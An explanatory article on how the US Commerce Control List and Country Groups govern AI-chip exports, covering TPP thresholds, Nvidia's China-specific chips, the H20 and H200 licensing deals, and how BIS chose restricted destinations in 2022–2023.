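# The Commerce Control List and how the United States chose where AI chips may be exported

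## What is the Commerce Control List, and how does it decide whether an export needs a licence?

The Commerce Control List (CCL) is the US government's list of civilian and dual-use items whose export can require a licence. Dual-use items have both commercial and military uses. The list includes rifles, thermal cameras, machine tools and encryption software. Since October 2022 it has also covered the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

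The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, maintains the list and decides on licence applications. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed in August 2018, and its rules form the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS does not write all of its rules itself. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing its latest chip rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

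The CCL lists items, not countries. The entry for each item cites a chart or a regulation elsewhere in the EAR, where the exporter looks up the destination country. When BIS started requiring licences for AI chips bound for Malaysia in November 2026, it did so by amending the regulation that the chip entries cite.

### What counts as an export, and which goods the rules reach

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is the movement of an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, as when a Thai company sells its servers to another company in Thailand. The 2018 act covers all three, so a chip remains under American jurisdiction long after the American seller has sold it.

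According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR. A customer could therefore rent time on a chip that no one could lawfully ship to that customer. The November 2026 rule closes only part of this gap.

The EAR apply to items inside the United States, American-made items anywhere, and some foreign-made items. Controls on AI chips depend heavily on that last category, because American companies design most of the leading chips and factories in Taiwan make them. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item that has never been in the United States can still be subject to the EAR. The rule covers a foreign-made item if the maker produced it directly from specified American technology or software, or in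 a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology.

US jurisdiction over an item does not by itself create a licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in November 2026 BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips but removed a worldwide licence requirement for them. A Taiwanese-made AI chip bound for France can therefore be subject to the EAR and still need no licence.

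BIS has also aimed versions of the rule at particular buyers and industries. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese companies involved in developing AI chips to its Entity List, a list of named parties to whom exports need a licence. The companies were marked "footnote 4", which meant that factories making chips for them would need BIS's permission to deliver, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A year later, BIS added versions for chipmaking equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

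### Classifying the item

An exporter starts by finding the item on the list. The CCL has ten categories:

- 0: nuclear materials, firearms and miscellaneous items
- 1: materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins
- 2: materials processing
- 3: electronics
- 4: computers
- 5: telecommunications and information security
- 6: sensors and lasers
- 7: navigation and avionics
- 8: marine
- 9: aerospace and propulsion

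Within each category, letters mark five product groups. A is for finished equipment and components, B for production and test equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which here means know-how such as blueprints and process instructions.

Every entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The third character, 0, indicates the type of control, and 90 is a serial number. A 0 in that position normally marks items that BIS controls for national security, but the reasons for control in 3A090 are regional stability and anti-terrorism, so the text of an entry is a more reliable guide than its number. Computers containing such chips have their own entry, 4A090, in the computer category.

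Letters after the number narrow the classification further, often by a measurable quantity. For example, the official online text, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, puts a rifle magazine for 17 to 50 rounds under paragraph .d of entry 0A501 and one for 16 rounds or fewer under paragraph .x. A magazine for more than 50 rounds is on the State Department's separate munitions list, not the CCL. AI chips are classified the same way, by computing power instead of rounds.

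Many servers contain encryption and so already fit an entry in category 5. BIS therefore added paragraphs ending in ".z" to several older entries, to mark products that belong under those entries but also reach the AI-chip thresholds.

An item that is subject to the EAR but not listed on the CCL is classified as EAR99. Paintball guns and firearms made before 1890 are examples. Most EAR99 items can be exported without a licence, though the buyer or the intended use can make one necessary.

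### Looking up the destination

Each entry gives its reasons for control as abbreviations, such as NS for national security, MT for missile technology and RS for regional stability. The entry usually pairs each reason with a column of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Country Chart*, a table with countries in the rows and reasons for control in the columns. The exporter needs a licence if the destination country's row has an X in any of the columns listed in the entry. Across all columns, Belgium's row has five Xs and Brazil's has eleven.

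A bolt-action hunting rifle falls under entry 0A501, and one of its reasons for control is regional stability (RS) Column 1. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the text of section 742.6 of the EAR, requires a licence to export items under that column anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, so a rifle going to Belgium needs one. Under RS Column 2, which is less strict, most items can go without a licence to India and to Country Group A:1. That group consists of most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact among some forty states.

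Some entries set their own licence requirements instead of using the chart. The entry for stun guns and electric cattle prods requires a licence for every destination except Canada, and the chart has no column for this requirement.

AI chips bypass it too. Their regional-stability line refers the exporter to a special provision, section 742.6(a)(6), which relies mainly on Country Groups, the lettered lists of countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps in another part of the EAR. Since 19 November 2026, an AI chip has needed a licence if it is going to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. It also needs one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names individually. Buyers in those five countries are exempt if they have an American headquarters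 or ultimate parent and the seller reports the transaction.

The same rule deleted the worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, which had been in the regulations since January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the requirement, but anyone who read section 742.6 before November would have thought it still applied.

Because of this design, BIS can change the treatment of AI chips for a whole country by moving that country from one group to another, without editing the chip entries. It can also move a country and edit the entries to keep a licence requirement in place. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to a friendlier group but wanted to keep the licence requirement for chips, so it added the country's name as a condition in the licence lines of 17 entries on the CCL.

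Unlike many other reasons for control, regional stability also has no international agreement behind it. According to the eCFR, only the United States maintains these controls. Other governments have no treaty duty to stop the same chip at their own borders, which is part of why the foreign direct product rule matters so much.

### What the Country Groups are for

BIS did not create any of these groups for AI chips. The A groups mostly make licence exceptions available, which are standing permissions to ship without applying for a licence, and the D groups mostly remove them.

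| Group | General purpose | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Closest partners, with the widest use of an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) | Lifts the licence requirement that a D group would impose, except for the UAE |
| A:6 | Partners with a narrower use of STA | Same effect, but Singapore has needed a licence since November 2026 |
| D:1 | National-security concern | Licence needed |
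| D:4 | Missile-technology concern | Licence needed |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | Licence needed, including for companies with headquarters there that buy from elsewhere |

The exclusion for A:5 and A:6 matters for countries that are also in a group such as D:4. Israel is in D:4 because of missile technology and in A:6 as a partner, so its status as the destination does not make a licence necessary for an AI chip.

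D:4 was originally meant to restrict exports of missile and drone technology, which has little to do with data centres. While the UAE was in the group, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone at an Emirati trade fair if the drone was subject to missile technology controls. Exports to D:4 countries also faced extra restrictions if the goods were for rockets or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. BIS later used the same group in its chip controls.

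D:5 follows the State Department's list of countries under an American arms embargo. Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* reports that the State Department changed its rules on Cambodia in November 2025 and that BIS removed the country from D:5 in February 2026. The removal also meant that companies headquartered in Phnom Penh no longer counted as companies from an arms-embargoed country under the chip rules.

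### Exceptions, and how BIS reviews an application

If an export needs a licence for its destination, the exporter checks whether an exception applies. Each exception has conditions, and an entry on the list can narrow it or rule it out. The rifle entry, for example, allows an exception for shipments of some parts worth up to $500, but rules out the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception for complete rifles, even to the closest US partners. Far fewer exceptions are available for AI chips than for most goods. In April 2024, amendments by the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers may use only those listed for the chips in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii).

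If no licence exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends on the review policy BIS has set for that kind of application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it presumes neither approval nor denial. Under a presumption of denial, BIS is expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, and under a policy of denial, approval is even less likely.

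Exports of the same product to the same Chinese city can therefore face the same licence requirement but have opposite prospects of approval. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, needs a licence for China whoever the buyer is. In the June 2026 text of section 742.6, BIS presumed approval if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and presumed denial for everyone else.

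Review policies also change faster than the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but the chips still needed a licence.

### When the buyer or the use matters more than the country

An exporter whose item doesn't need a licence for its destination still has to check part 744 of the EAR, which covers end users and end uses. Part 744 can require a licence even for an EAR99 item going to a close ally.

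An export may also need a licence because the recipient is on the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes a typical round of additions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for every item subject to the EAR going to the listed companies, usually with a presumption of denial. It added companies for reasons that included diverting American goods to Russia and misleading officials during checks on where goods had ended up. The companies were in Türkiye, India, Malaysia and Singapore as well as in Russia and China. China still accounts for most additions in many rounds, including 23 of the 32 in BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).

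Buyers can try to avoid restrictions on listed companies by using a different name. BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to certain affiliates of those companies, but then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

AI chips are also subject to a broader check, the headquarters test. An exporter needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer is located. The test began in November 2023 as an end-user rule in part 744. For the most powerful chips, the January 2025 rule moved it into the worldwide requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then declined to enforce, which left exporters unsure whether the test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that it had been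 in force all along.

The November 2026 rule added an end-use check for data centres. A seller now needs a licence, in any country, if it knows that the chips will supply a large amount of computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by deliberately not asking.

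### One server, three destinations

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server that falls under 4A090.a, the paragraph for computers containing the most powerful AI chips.

A German carmaker might order an AI chip, for example. Germany is in Country Group A:5 and in none of the D groups that matter for chips, so the destination creates no licence requirement. The manufacturer still checks the Entity List, who owns the carmaker and how it plans to use the chip. If the buyer were the German subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing, the same shipment would need a licence.

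A bank in Dubai orders the next one. The UAE is also in A:5 now, which would normally mean the manufacturer doesn't need a licence. But in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips except where the recipient and every end user are Emirati government agencies or companies on an approved list. The bank is neither, so the manufacturer has to apply. The law firm alert Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) confirms that an Emirati company that is not on the approved list gains nothing from the country's new status. BIS described the November additions as supplementing its existing licence requirements, so these terms should still hold.

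The last order comes from a cloud company in Shanghai. China is in D:5, so the manufacturer needs a licence whoever owns the buyer. BIS will presume denial unless the server's chips fall below set limits on computing power and memory bandwidth. If they do, it will consider the application case by case.

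## Which AI chips does the list catch, and which of them may be sold to China?

Whether a processor falls under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List depends on how much arithmetic it can do each second and how much of that capacity it has for its chip area. The limits for sales to China, set in January 2026, combine computing power with memory speed.

### The entries for chips and servers

Entry 3A090 has three paragraphs. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful AI processors, and .b covers a band of weaker ones. BIS added .c in December 2024 to cover high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for each square millimetre of its package.

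Entry 4A090 covers circuit boards and other components as well as whole computers. A server belongs in 4A090.a if any one of its chips meets the limits in 3A090.a. The server's combined computing power doesn't matter, so a rack of several hundred chips that each fall just short of the limits in 3A090 is not covered by 4A090. The end-use rules in part 744 could still apply to it.

The original controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also applied to any other item on the CCL that met the same performance limits. Exporters had to work out for themselves which items those were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) then replaced that wording with new ".z" paragraphs in nine entries. For instance, a server with encryption and a 3A090 chip is now classified under 5A002.z.

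Applications to export these products require extra paperwork. According to the August 2026 copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, the exporter has to state the shipment's total computing power and attach a purchase order, which can be conditional on the licence. BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity on the order.

### Computing power and density

The regulatory measure of computing power is total processing performance (TPP):

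TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. Manufacturers' datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually apply the formula by multiplying the datasheet speed by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies.

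Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip can often handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, in which case both give about the same TPP. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Datasheets tend to advertise speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. The regulations use the speed for dense calculations, which is typically half the sparse speed.

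Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Without a density test, a designer could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and a buyer could wire them together again. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips, so a designer can't lower the density figure by adding a cheap die with older, flat transistors.

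BIS set the thresholds in October 2023. Each row of the table is a separate way for a chip to qualify.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, which keeps most gaming hardware off the list. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, was too fast for the exemption. It performs about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 5,300. Nvidia then sold a slower version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 2023 rule also created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for fast gaming chips and for data-centre chips in paragraph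 .b. Under this exception, the seller notifies BIS before shipping and waits for a response.

A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know their performance. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore began to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless the factory can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer or because a trusted packaging company has confirmed that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the 3A090 entry in February. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence.

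### The bandwidth test that Nvidia designed around

The October 2022 version of 3A090 set a similar limit on computing power but had no density test. Instead, it covered a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The rule included connection speed because developers train a large model on thousands of processors at once. The processors spend much of their time passing intermediate results to each other, so a slow connection leaves them waiting.

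Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, had a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but a connection speed of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it cut the connection speed of the newer H100 from 900 to 400 GB/s and called the result the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both modified chips to China without a licence.

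BIS dropped the bandwidth test in October 2023 because a seller could stay under the limit without reducing a chip's computing power. Engineers could also work around a slower connection. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model, one of the strongest open models of its time, on 2,048 H800s. Under the new test, both the A800 and the H800 met the criteria of paragraph .a on TPP alone.

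The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had also rewritten the entry to make it simpler. Some companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said the new text would require fewer calculations.

### Four Nvidia chips

These figures come from Nvidia's specifications, except for the H20's, which were reported when the chip came out, and the B200's die area, which is an estimate. Speeds are for dense 8-bit arithmetic.

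| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | None |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 1,600 | About 22 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |

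Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 with sparsity, so the figure without sparsity is half that, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold for paragraph .a, so the paragraph covers the H100 whatever its performance density. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is identical. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, joins two large dies in one package, and their computing power is counted together.

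Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, keeping it just below the thresholds. Its die is the size of the H100's, but most of the computing power is disabled. At the H20's density, paragraph .b applies from a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has 2,368. Paragraph .b also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density is at least 3.2, but the H20's density is only 2.9. Nvidia prepared two smaller chips for China at the same time. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 threshold, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544, just under 1,600.

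Nvidia did not have to limit the H20's memory, because neither TPP nor performance density takes it into account. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed matters most when people are using a trained model, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text. The H20 was therefore good for running a large model, though poor for training one.

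### The H20 licence requirement and the 15% deal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS imposed the requirement by sending the company a letter, which it can do when it sees a risk in a particular product or use, and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. The letter also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

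The policy lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put the deal into effect.

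Permission to sell the H20 to China had little effect, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. They also summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The January 2026 rule

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP).

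The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into the regulations on 15 January 2026 by changing its license review policy for China and Macau. To get case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is well below both limits, while the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is less than 1% below the TPP limit. The B200 exceeds both limits, so BIS still reviews applications to export it with a presumption of denial.

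The new review policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments directly from Taiwan to China, so the chips have to pass through the United States first. The government can then collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes. An independent laboratory can also test the chips before they leave. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It checks a sample from each shipment to confirm that the computing power, memory and connection speeds match those in the application.

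The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The total computing power of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. For a single model, the cap amounts to half the number of chips, so if American customers had bought two million H200s by then, Chinese customers could buy up to one million.

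The cap also discourages Nvidia from making another chip only for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

Other conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no one on the Entity List will have access to them, in person or over a network. It must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers. It must also list any remote renters of the chips who are located in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. Unless BIS agrees, a cloud provider may not give the weights of a model trained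 on the chips (the numbers the model learned in training) to a user the exporter hasn't disclosed.

These customer checks are weaker than the hardware test. A laboratory in the United States can measure a chip's speed before it ships, but most information about who will use it comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

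Oddly, the rule also means that BIS would consider an application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou case by case, but would presume denial if the same chips were going to an Alibaba data centre in Frankfurt.

### What Washington approved and what reached China

Licence records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the records show that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The rest were not necessarily refused, since some applications may still be pending.

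The records cover Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives some of the quantities: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not by itself prohibit exports to a company, and the January rule uses a separate definition of a military end user.

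The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that officials disagreed over how quickly to approve the exports. Three people told the publication that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors to run models.

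Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, received the first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, because Beijing counts it as outside the mainland while BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020. Chips going there would therefore not face the presumption of denial that applies to Chinese companies' sites abroad.

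By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Small quantities had also entered through intermediaries.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason, and the halt may be temporary. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts sales of licensed chips at $2.4 billion for the quarter ending 25 October.

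The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 H200s, each would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for about 2 million yuan, or more than $30,000 per chip, and prices have recently risen. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. The revenue figure is more reliable because it comes from Nvidia's accounts, and it suggests sales of tens of thousands of chips that quarter.

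### The arguments over selling to China

BIS defends the January rule as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. The rule's conditions are supposed to keep China's computing capacity below that of the United States. As written, they do so for each product, because American customers get at least twice as much of any eligible chip and only they can buy Blackwell freely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues on commercial grounds that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Trump administration officials have also argued that Chinese developers who use American chips will keep writing software for them, leaving less business for Chinese rivals such as Huawei.

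The critics object mainly that the chips have military uses. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security itself justified the controls by saying that AI models trained on such chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Its November 2026 rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of large data centres abroad, still relies on much the same reasoning. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, cited the chips' military potential when they demanded the licensing information from Kessler in a letter published by Meeks's office.

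Many Republicans agree with them. Mast warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The following week, his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would give Congress a say over chip licences (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post on X that said it would restrict the President in dealing with China, ArcaMax reported.

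The publication of the licence records gave critics new material. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help deliver chips to Chinese customers. When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had allowed it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Critics can also ask why BIS restricts sales to Malaysia or Thailand to keep chips from China while licensing direct sales to China, though the strongest chips it licenses for sale there are a generation behind.

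This dispute depends largely on whether American sales would slow China's own chip industry. Nvidia's supporters expect Chinese companies to stay with American hardware if they can get it. The companies do seem to want it. The H200 is still better than Chinese alternatives in some respects, and by the end of October the price of an eight-chip server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, according to AsiaOne. But the Chinese government saw this dependence as a danger and held the chips at the border, and licensing the H200 can't keep China reliant on American chips if most of them aren't let in.

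Beijing's resistance also means that the critics' worst case, in which China gets hundreds of thousands of H200s and closes the gap, has not yet happened. Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's products. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

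## How were the first destinations chosen in 2022 and 2023?

In October 2022, the controls on AI chips applied only to exports to China. By November 2023, they applied to more than 40 other countries, including Kazakhstan, Qatar and Moldova. BIS started with China because of what China might do with the chips. It added the other countries mainly because chips might pass through them to Chinese users.

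### China, then Macau

The government began with letters to companies. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, because of the risk that military users there would get them. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a general rule, but only for China. BIS had already required a licence for everything on the Commerce Control List going to Russia since soon after the invasion of Ukraine.

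A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the choice of China in its answers to 43 public comments on the rule. BIS said China was using advanced computers for military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. It said China was also using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS mentioned surveillance too, and pointed to the police bureaus in Xinjiang that it had put on the Entity List in 2019.

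These reasons alone don't justify controlling exports to a whole country, since BIS could have restricted sales only to the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers. BIS justified the wider control by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies and the military share technology. It said this makes it much harder for exporters or the US government to identify purely civilian sales. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips.

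Other commenters complained that BIS had given them no time to prepare. BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

BIS extended the October rule to Macau in January 2023. Like Hong Kong, Macau is a special administrative region of China with its own customs territory. BIS already treated Hong Kong as part of China, so the rule applied there automatically, but Macau was still a separate destination. For about three months, an American company could ship an A100 to Macau without the licence it would have needed for Zhuhai, the mainland city across the border. BIS said it made the change because Macau is part of China and chips sent there could end up on the mainland.

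Macau has few AI developers of its own, so its addition was the first time BIS extended the chip controls to a place because of where the chips might go next. The later rules all use the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5" because China is in D:5, but Macau has its own row in the table of Country Groups and no D:5 mark.

### The letters about the Middle East

In August 2023 Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed another licence requirement. It applied to some A100 and H100 products for certain customers outside China, including customers in some Middle Eastern countries. Reuters reported that AMD had received a similar letter.

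BIS doesn't publish such letters, so the customers, the countries and the reason stayed secret. The Commerce Department said only that it had not blocked chip sales to the Middle East, but it could have required a licence for them without blocking them. Earlier that month the Financial Times had reported that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 H100s and that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had secured thousands of Nvidia chips. BIS was probably already worried about diversion, since it gave that reason when it extended the controls to the whole Gulf two months later.

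A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS needed a rule to cover every seller. Without a rule, a reseller that had not received a letter could have kept selling its stock of H100s to the same customers.

### The October 2023 rule

BIS announced that rule on 17 October 2023 in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The release's full title refers to "Countries of Concern", but its subtitle mentions only the modernisation of China's military.

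In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes three ways in which Chinese companies were getting around the 2022 controls:

- Chips were reaching China through other countries. BIS wanted to obstruct these routes, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC".
- Chinese companies were buying chips through their foreign subsidiaries.
- Chinese companies were using data centres outside China that contained controlled chips, and in some cases running them.

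For the second and third, BIS cited "credible open source reporting", which presumably means press articles. It said it had also drawn on public comments and information from the intelligence agencies. It named none of the articles or companies, gave no number of chips, and didn't identify any of the added countries as a route to China. BIS gave little public evidence for adding more than 40 countries, though it may have had classified evidence that it couldn't describe.

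Its response to the first problem was to require a licence for any country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. These were the main additions:

| Group | What the group is for | Countries added for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National-security concern | Vietnam, Laos, Mongolia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova |
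| D:4 | Missile-technology concern | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Jordan, Egypt, Pakistan |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, Myanmar, Afghanistan and others |

The D:5 row changed little for countries such as Iran, Russia and North Korea, which already faced much broader restrictions. The rule mattered more in the Gulf, Central Asia and Vietnam, where data-centre companies could previously buy an H100 without a licence unless one of the unpublished letters required one.

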